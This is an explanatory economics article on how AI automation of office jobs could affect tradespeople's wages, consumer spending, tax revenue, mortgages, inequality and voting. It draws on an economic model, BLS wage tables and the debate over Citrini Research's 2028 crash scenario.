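In the model, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in the intelligence sector falls. (The opinion article says that the share has to rise, which is evidently a slip.) In the ADP payroll data, employment in the most exposed occupations has grown slightly more slowly than employment overall, which suggests that a small decline in that share may have begun. A falling share would not necessarily lower wages, because the scale effect could still outweigh it.

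### How the model differs from the real trades

The model's least realistic assumption is that workers move freely between jobs. In the model, a laid-off analyst can become an electrician at once and earn the same as everyone else. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that changing jobs is costly, and that wages could drop in the short to medium run even if automation eventually raised them.

Barriers to entry would also divide the gains and losses unevenly. If licensing and training kept the number of electricians nearly constant, electricians would benefit from the scale effect with little crowding, and their pay could rise a lot. This is close to what Chris Power of Hadrian predicts. People who couldn't enter the trade would crowd into warehouses, restaurants and unlicensed building work, where pay would fall.

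The model's single wage for physical work obscures this difference. Its physical sector includes about 30 percent of US workers, or roughly 46 million people, and fewer than 2 percent of them are electricians. The sector's average pay could fall while electricians' pay rose. The opposite could happen if many apprentices qualified just as a building boom ended. Tylenda expects demand for fast-food workers, cleaners and home health aides as well as for electricians. The first three jobs are far easier to enter than the trades, so they would probably take in many more displaced workers.

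When Kording and Marinescu double the stock of physical capital in their model, wages rise faster and reach a higher peak, because each newcomer has more to work with. They suggest subsidizing investment in sectors such as construction while slowing the automation of office work. For the trades, that would mean more projects and machinery as well as more training places. The model assumes that somebody buys everything the economy produces, which may not hold if high earners lose their salaries.

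### Robots in welding and construction

Kording and Marinescu assume that machines can't profitably replace physical workers, because robot prices have fallen much more slowly than AI prices. Adjusted for inflation, the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, or roughly 5 percent a year. The price of using AI for a given task halves about every six months.

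Past robot prices may be a poor guide, though, because hardware is only one of the limits on what robots can do. A robot arm can already move a welding torch more steadily than a person, but it has trouble when the parts don't fit, the joint is hard to reach or the drawing is wrong. If better software solves those problems, robots could become much more useful without getting cheaper. Acemoglu calls the combination of AI and robotics the "big, big, big wildcard" and estimates that physical tasks make up about half of all US work.

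Welding is the most exposed of the main trades to automation. Car factories have used welding robots for decades, because thousands of identical joints pass the same spot. Smaller workshops can now buy robot arms that a welder programs by physically guiding them through the movement. If such a system cost $150,000 installed and did the work of one welder costing $75,000 a year with benefits, it would pay for itself in two years, provided the shop had enough repeat work to keep it busy.

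Most welders work in manufacturing, where this kind of repetition is common. Pipe welders and others who work on building sites are harder to replace, because each joint is different and the machine has to be brought to it.

Construction robots still do narrow, repetitive jobs that need little judgment, such as marking out floor plans, drilling holes in ceilings and tying reinforcing steel. An electrician in an old building has to find the existing wires, work around pipes and decide what is safe to leave in place, and no robot on the market does that.

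Contractors expect AI to change their offices more than their sites. When the Associated General Contractors of America asked in 2026 where AI would have the greatest impact in their firms, 67 percent named estimating and bidding, 66 percent document and contract review, and 62 percent scheduling and planning. Tradespeople often move into these jobs when physical work becomes too hard on their bodies, and former office workers would be better qualified for them than for other construction jobs. On sites, contractors mostly expect AI and robots to take over repetitive tasks, raise productivity and improve safety.

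Higher productivity could still reduce the number of tradespeople contractors need. If tools let each electrician do 20 percent more work and customers wanted no more wiring than before, contractors would need 17 percent fewer electricians. For those in the trade, that would be much like a 20 percent inflow of newcomers. The Bureau's projection of 9 percent growth by 2035 implies that demand will rise faster than output per electrician. But an apprentice who starts in 2027 would be only three years past qualifying by 2035, so most of her career would come after the projection ends.

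## What the loss of high salaries would do to spending, taxes, inequality and politics

The 1.69 million software developers on US payrolls earn about $250 billion a year, and the 757,000 electricians earn about $54 billion. These totals are headcounts multiplied by mean pay. Using median pay instead would understate the developers' total by $20 billion and the total for all US workers by $2.9 trillion, or 27 percent.

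The table applies the same calculation to May 2025 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which exclude overtime, stock and most bonuses.

| Group | Jobs | Mean pay | Total pay | Share of all wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 155.5 million | $69,770 | $10.85 trillion | 100% |
| Management | 11.1 million | $145,260 | $1.62 trillion | 14.9% |
| Business and financial operations | 10.5 million | $95,230 | $1.00 trillion | 9.2% |
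| Computer and mathematical | 5.3 million | $120,080 | $632 billion | 5.8% |
| – Software developers | 1.69 million | $148,100 | $250 billion | 2.3% |
| Construction and extraction | 6.4 million | $65,360 | $420 billion | 3.9% |
| – Electricians | 0.76 million | $71,490 | $54 billion | 0.5% |
| Customer service representatives | 2.7 million | $46,590 | $126 billion | 1.2% |
| General office clerks | 2.5 million | $46,420 | $114 billion | 1.1% |

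Managers, business and finance specialists, and computer workers hold 17 percent of US jobs and earn 30 percent of wages. Customer service representatives and general office clerks together outnumber developers three to one but earn slightly less in total, about $240 billion.

### If a fifth of developers lost their jobs

A fifth of developers is about 338,000 people. If they all became electricians at that trade's mean pay, they would lose $76,610 each per year, or $26 billion in total. If none of them found work, they would lose $50 billion a year.

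So many newcomers would increase the number of electricians by 45 percent and probably push down the trade's pay. If pay responded as in the milder of the two cases used earlier for a 20 percent inflow, it would fall 14 percent, and the total loss would rise to about $37 billion. Existing electricians would lose about $7 billion of this, although their customers would pay less for wiring.

The loss also depends on which developers employers cut. If they cut the lowest-paid fifth, who earn roughly $82,000 on average, and those developers moved to jobs at electricians' pay, the loss would be only about $4 billion. This case deserves some weight because AI has so far mainly reduced the hiring of young workers.

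Even a $50 billion loss in developers' pay would be less than half a percent of US wages, so it could hardly cause a recession on its own. Losses across most office work could cause one, since a fifth of the pay in management, business and computer occupations is $650 billion, or 6 percent of all wages.

### How much spending depends on high earners

Estimates of the top tenth of households' share of consumer spending differ by a factor of two. Moody's Analytics puts it at 45.8 percent for 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Moody's earlier figure was 49.2 percent, before it changed how it treats taxes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey gives 22.9 percent for 2024. The average household in the top tenth spends 4.6 times as much as the average US household by Moody's current estimate, and 2.3 times as much by the Bureau's.

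Moody's infers each income group's spending from its saving. Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, explains that Moody's uses data on assets to estimate how much each group saves, then counts the rest of the group's disposable income as spending. The economist Antoine Levy objects that the top tenth receives only 30 to 37 percent of income after taxes and government benefits. High earners also save a larger share of their income, so their share of spending must be lower still.

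The household survey, by contrast, probably understates the top tenth's share of spending, because rich people are reluctant to answer it. The Dallas Fed found that the top fifth of households received about 47 percent of income in that survey, but 60 percent in a Federal Reserve survey that covers the rich better. The top tenth's true share of spending is therefore probably between a quarter and a third. Even Mark Zandi, the Moody's economist who produced the higher estimate, says he is more confident that the share has risen than he is about its level.

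A household needs an income of roughly $250,000 to be in the top tenth, so a couple who are both developers would usually qualify, but a single developer on median pay would not. Not all of the top tenth's spending depends on salaries, because many of the richest households live partly on investments. Fortune (2026) reports that rising asset values have given the top fifth more confidence to spend. If AI raised share prices while eliminating office jobs, some households in the top tenth would cut back and others would spend more.

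### Income tax

Federal income tax depends on high earners much more than spending does. The top tenth of filers paid about 70 percent of the tax in 2023, at an average rate of 20.9 percent, according to the Tax Foundation. But the top 1 percent paid 38.4 percent (National Taxpayers Union Foundation, 2026), and much of their income comes from businesses and investments. The rest of the top tenth, which includes many well-paid employees, paid about a third of the total.

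Because tax rates rise with income, tax revenue falls faster than pay. Under the 2025 rules, a single developer with the mean salary and no other income owes about $24,600 in federal income tax, and an electrician with the mean wage owes about $7,200. A developer who became an electrician at those wages would earn 52 percent less and owe 71 percent less income tax. If a fifth of developers made that move, the government would lose about $10 billion a year in income and payroll taxes.

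Taxes on profits would replace some of the lost revenue. An employer that no longer pays a developer $148,100 also saves $11,300 in payroll tax. If the whole saving became profit, the company would owe 21 percent of it, about $33,500, compared with the $47,300 in income and payroll taxes that the salary generated. Shareholders also pay tax on dividends, but only around a quarter of US shares are held in taxable accounts. If the employer spent the saving on AI instead, it would have no extra profit to tax, and tax revenue would depend on how much the AI companies earned.

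### Mortgages and unemployment benefits

A common lending guideline limits housing payments to 28 percent of gross income, or $3,170 a month for a developer with the median salary. The same payment would take 60 percent of an electrician's median wage and 91 percent of a first-year apprentice's $42,000. A developer retraining as an electrician would need savings, a working partner or a cheaper home to get through the apprenticeship.

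Unemployment benefits would do little to help a laid-off developer. States typically replace about half of a worker's previous pay, but only up to a weekly maximum, and most stop paying after 26 weeks. California's maximum has been $450 for two decades, which is 17 percent of the median developer's weekly pay of $2,615. A customer service representative on median pay would get about $430 there, or half her pay. Florida's maximum is only $275, while Washington State's is more than $1,000.

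A developer who loses her salary but has savings may keep up her mortgage payments for months by canceling holidays and postponing a new kitchen. Her lost income would then begin to affect the trades, because tradespeople would have installed that kitchen.

### How lost salaries would reach the trades

US homeowners spend roughly $500 billion a year on improvements and repairs, equal to about 5 percent of all wages. Suppose households cut this spending by 5 cents for every dollar of pay they lose, and 40 percent of the cut comes out of on-site workers' wages. If a fifth of developers became electricians, the drop in their pay would eliminate work for about 8,000 people in the trades. A $650 billion loss of pay across office occupations would eliminate about 207,000 construction trades jobs, or 4 percent of the total, while millions of people were looking for new work.

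The real effect could be larger, because people who keep their jobs also postpone renovations when they are worried, and fewer people buy new houses. Construction employment fell by about 30 percent between 2006 and 2011, far more than household income did.

Career prospects alone can affect homebuilding. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, used more than 18 million résumés and local wage data to estimate "career values," the lifetime earnings people could expect from their occupation and location, accounting for the chance of moving to a better-paid occupation. When career values were one standard deviation higher, areas issued about 23 percent more housing permits per person.

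A housing boom also improves local careers, so a simple comparison could mislead. Petrova and colleagues therefore used the career values of the same occupations in distant labor markets, which local homebuilding shouldn't affect. Their result suggests that if software developers began to doubt their career prospects, homebuilders could lose orders before many developers lost their jobs.

Tradespeople who work on data centers, hospitals or the power grid depend much less on office workers' incomes than those who work on homes. Software layoffs would threaten an electrician who rewires houses in San Jose more than one who wires a data center in Virginia.

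### Citrini Research's scenario

The best-known account of how lost salaries could damage the whole economy is Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), which the investment research firm published on February 22 in the form of a memo from June 2028. Citrini calls it "a scenario, not a prediction." It goes as follows:

1. By late 2025, AI coding tools let companies rebuild much of the software they rent. Software suppliers have to cut prices, so they lay off staff and spend the savings on AI.
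2. Other employers do the same, and cancel software licenses as they shed office staff. AI shopping agents then take away the fees that companies earn on travel booking, insurance, home sales and card payments.
3. Laid-off professionals take worse jobs and push down pay there. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000.
4. People who have lost high salaries spend less, and so do people who fear they will be next. Companies with falling sales buy more AI to protect their profits, which leads to more layoffs.
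5. In 2027, software companies default on their loans, and some of the losses reach life insurers.
6. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2 percent, US share prices are 38 percent below their peak, and federal revenue is 12 percent below forecast. House prices in San Francisco have fallen 11 percent in a year, and investors have begun to doubt whether borrowers can repay $13 trillion of mortgages.

Openings in construction and the trades hold fairly steady in this story, but real wages fall there too.

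Several software and finance stocks fell after the memo appeared. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this was the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction."

Noah Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, points out that Citrini's scenario combines the claim that AI will destroy many office jobs with the claim that this will crash the economy. He takes no position on the first and considers the second unlikely. He also criticizes Citrini for not using an explicit economic model, because without one its assumptions are hard to check.

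Citrini says white-collar workers account for about 75 percent of discretionary spending, and that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment would cut such spending by 3 to 4 percent. If the 2 percent who lost their jobs were typical of the group and stopped all discretionary spending, the direct fall would be only 1.5 percent. The rest would have to come from cuts by people who still had jobs. Citrini also attributes more than half of all consumer spending to the top tenth, which is higher than even the Moody's estimate.

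### How fast employers could replace office workers

The scenario depends on employers replacing office workers within about two years. In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor, and Akhil Rajan, a law student, expect slower change outside a few sectors such as software. They note that automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last US operator kept her job until the 1980s. Customers also want reliable service, which gives established companies an advantage even when they use older technology.

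*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a similar argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Replacing office work would also take far more computing power than companies now use. If demand drove the price of computing above the cost of human labor for some tasks, employers would keep people doing those tasks.

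But if the price of using AI keeps halving every six months, it will fall by a factor of 64 in three years. Demand would have to grow extremely fast to outweigh that. Citadel's evidence that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year also dates from early 2026 and doesn't show how many of those jobs were open to beginners.

John Loeber argues in *Contra Citrini7* that the software industry can absorb more labor than people expect because software still has so much room to improve. A programmer in 2020 could do what would have taken hundreds of years of work in 1970, and users still wanted better software.

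Even those the Carnegie Endowment calls "the alarmed" expect AI to take roughly a decade, not two years, to replace a large part of white-collar labor. With unemployment at 4.0 percent in November 2026, the US economy would have to deteriorate very quickly to match Citrini's dates. But slower displacement could still cause large losses, and delaying it by two years would not help someone with 20 years left on a mortgage.

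### Where the saved pay would go

Citrini describes AI's output as "Ghost GDP," which appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the rest of the economy. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, replies that this is impossible, because every dollar of output is income for somebody. If labor's share of income falls from 56 to 46 percent, as in Citrini's scenario, the owners of capital receive the difference. They spend part of it and save the rest, and their savings finance investment. The scenario itself includes such investment, with AI companies spending $150 to $200 billion on data centers every quarter.

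Albrecht's accounting is right, but it doesn't guarantee that spending won't fall. Suppose developers lose $50 billion in pay and would have spent 80 percent of it, while shareholders gain $50 billion and spend 30 percent. Consumer spending would then fall by $25 billion, and investment, exports or government spending would have to rise by that amount to keep total demand the same. If investment in data centers made up the difference, electricians would gain work on those sites while other tradespeople lost work on kitchen renovations.

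Lower prices could also offset some of the harm from lost salaries. Albrecht and Citadel both argue that cheaper office work lowers companies' costs and, through competition, their prices. Customers can then spend more on other things, which creates jobs elsewhere. According to Citadel, Citrini repeats a mistake that John Maynard Keynes made in 1930, when he predicted a 15-hour working week. Productivity rose as he expected, but people used the gains to buy more.

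How far prices fall depends on competition between AI companies, as Rajan and Rajan explain. If a few companies control the best AI, they can charge high prices and keep most of the gains. Displaced office workers would then compete for jobs as waiters and gardeners, and eventually as plumbers and masons. If many companies sell similar AI, it will be cheap, and the businesses that use it can cut prices and expand. Rajan and Rajan consider the competitive outcome more likely given current trends.

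Lower prices would not reduce existing mortgage payments, however. A developer who took an electrician's job would owe the same $3,170 a month even if legal advice and insurance became much cheaper.

Falling house prices need not lead to mass defaults either. One of the borrowers Citrini describes put 20 percent down on an $800,000 home and owes $640,000. If its price fell 11 percent, she could sell it for $712,000, pay 6 percent in selling costs, repay the bank and keep about $29,000. Defaults would become much more likely if prices fell 25 percent, because the sale would no longer cover the loan.

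In an interview on the podcast High Variance, Ioana Marinescu, who co-wrote the model of physical and intelligence work, also disputes the economics of a scenario that had moved markets, evidently Citrini's. In her model, wages can rise even as office jobs disappear. But the model assumes full employment and buyers for everything companies produce, so it can't show whether a fall in spending would cause a recession.

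### What governments could do

In an ordinary recession, the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates and Congress sends money to households. Smith thinks these measures would work if AI did cause a slump. But an Atlantic article excerpted in beSpacific's *The Worst-Case Future for White-Collar Workers* warns that Washington might be unable to restore hiring as it has before.

Both could be partly right. Lower interest rates and government checks could support total spending, and lower rates would help homebuilders in particular. But neither would make employers want human analysts again if AI did the same work for less. The government could prevent 10 percent unemployment, and many former analysts could still end up in much worse jobs.

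Marinescu proposes "AI Adjustment Insurance" and a "Digital Dividend." According to the podcast Justified Posteriors, the insurance is modeled on Trade Adjustment Assistance. This federal program helped workers who lost jobs to imports until Congress let it lapse in 2022. Its wage insurance paid workers aged 50 and older half the difference between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 over two years, if they earned no more than $50,000 in the new job.

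At those limits, a 50-year-old developer who started an apprenticeship would get back only about 5 percent of the $184,000 she lost in the first two years. A computer user support specialist would lose about $36,000 and get back 28 percent of it. A program for displaced professionals would need much higher limits, and voters might not want to subsidize people who used to earn $136,000.

Rajan and Rajan also say that officials would struggle to tell workers displaced by AI from those who lost their jobs for other reasons, and to identify which profits came from AI. If governments instead paid generous benefits to all unemployed workers, they argue, employers would have to offer higher wages to attract workers, and some would create fewer jobs.

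### Inequality among workers and between workers and owners

Workers' pay becomes more equal if AI eliminates high salaries, but less equal if it eliminates clerical jobs first, because people near the middle fall toward the bottom. In either case, the owners of capital may receive the savings.

A small example economy shows all three effects. It has three service workers who earn $35,000 each, three clerks who earn $45,000, two electricians who earn $63,000, two developers who earn $136,000 and one business owner with an income of $200,000. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and close to 1 if one person has nearly all the income. In the table, displaced workers take existing kinds of jobs at current pay, and the owner keeps everything saved on wages.

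| | Gini, ten workers | Gini, including the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Both developers become electricians | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| All three clerks become service workers | 0.30 | 0.38 |

When the developers lose their salaries, inequality falls by half among the workers but rises in the economy as a whole. Lower prices would pass some of the owner's gain on to customers.

In a 2025 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Emma Rockall, Marina Tavares and Carlo Pizzinelli found a similar split using a model based on British households. In the model, AI lowered the Gini coefficient for wages by roughly 0.02, because it displaced well-paid workers, but raised the Gini coefficient for wealth by roughly 0.07. High earners own more shares, so some would recover part of their lost pay through investments.

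The best estimates for the clerical case come from studies of earlier automation. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo calculated in 2022 that the automation of routine work explained 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016, when pay became much more unequal. Clerks and factory workers bore much of the damage. AI could repeat this pattern if it replaces customer service representatives sooner than developers.

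Owners' gains could last a long time. In Britain during the early Industrial Revolution, output per person grew while wages stagnated, which the economic historian Robert Allen named "Engels' pause." Lichtenberg reports that analysts at the Bank of America Institute see a similar pattern in recent US data, with productivity gains going mainly to profits. Most workers could therefore be no better off for decades even if the economy avoids Citrini's crash.

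### How displaced workers might vote

Worse career prospects were associated with more support for Donald Trump in 2016. Petrova and colleagues found that Trump's vote share was about 0.67 percentage points higher for each one standard deviation fall in career values, after controlling for the Republican share in 2012. He won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than 0.8 points each, so shifts of this size can matter. But they are cautious about claiming that worse prospects caused the additional support.

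Industrial robots were one reason prospects got worse. Each additional robot per 1,000 workers reduced local career values by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. Two-thirds of this came from lower wages and the rest from worse chances of moving into a better-paid occupation, so even workers who kept their jobs could end up worse off. People with 6 to 20 years of experience lost the most.

Thomas Kurer studied European workers in routine jobs, including clerks, and concluded that losing status relative to others, more than poverty, drove support for right-wing populist parties. If the same holds for office workers threatened by AI, politics could change well before unemployment rises much.

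Losing a job can also move people to the left on economic policy. Yotam Margalit surveyed the same Americans repeatedly during the Great Recession and found that those who lost their jobs became more supportive of welfare spending. The effect was larger among Republicans than Democrats, and it faded as people found work again. A former accountant stuck in a much worse job might keep her new views longer than someone who was briefly unemployed.

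These results apply only partly to well-paid graduates. Petrova and colleagues found that robots reduced career values by similar amounts for people with and without college degrees, but they didn't show that graduates changed their votes to the same extent. Their data also end before generative AI, and the damage from robots was concentrated in manufacturing areas, several of them in closely contested states.

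Many developers live in California, Washington and New York, which already vote heavily Democratic. If these developers turned to populists, they would probably affect party primaries and local elections more than presidential results. Factory workers could blame imports or immigration for their job losses, while displaced developers could more easily blame AI companies. Citrini imagines an "Occupy Silicon Valley" movement blockading those companies' offices, which would be closer to left-wing populism than to Trump's.

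Clerks live all over the country and their jobs resemble those in Kurer's study, so the existing evidence is probably a better guide to their reaction than to developers'. The closest evidence on young graduates comes from Germany, where Kurer and Briitta van Staalduinen found that people whose jobs fell short of what their upbringing had led them to expect were less likely to support mainstream parties. A computer science graduate who can't get a first job as a developer fits that description, even though she has never lost a job.
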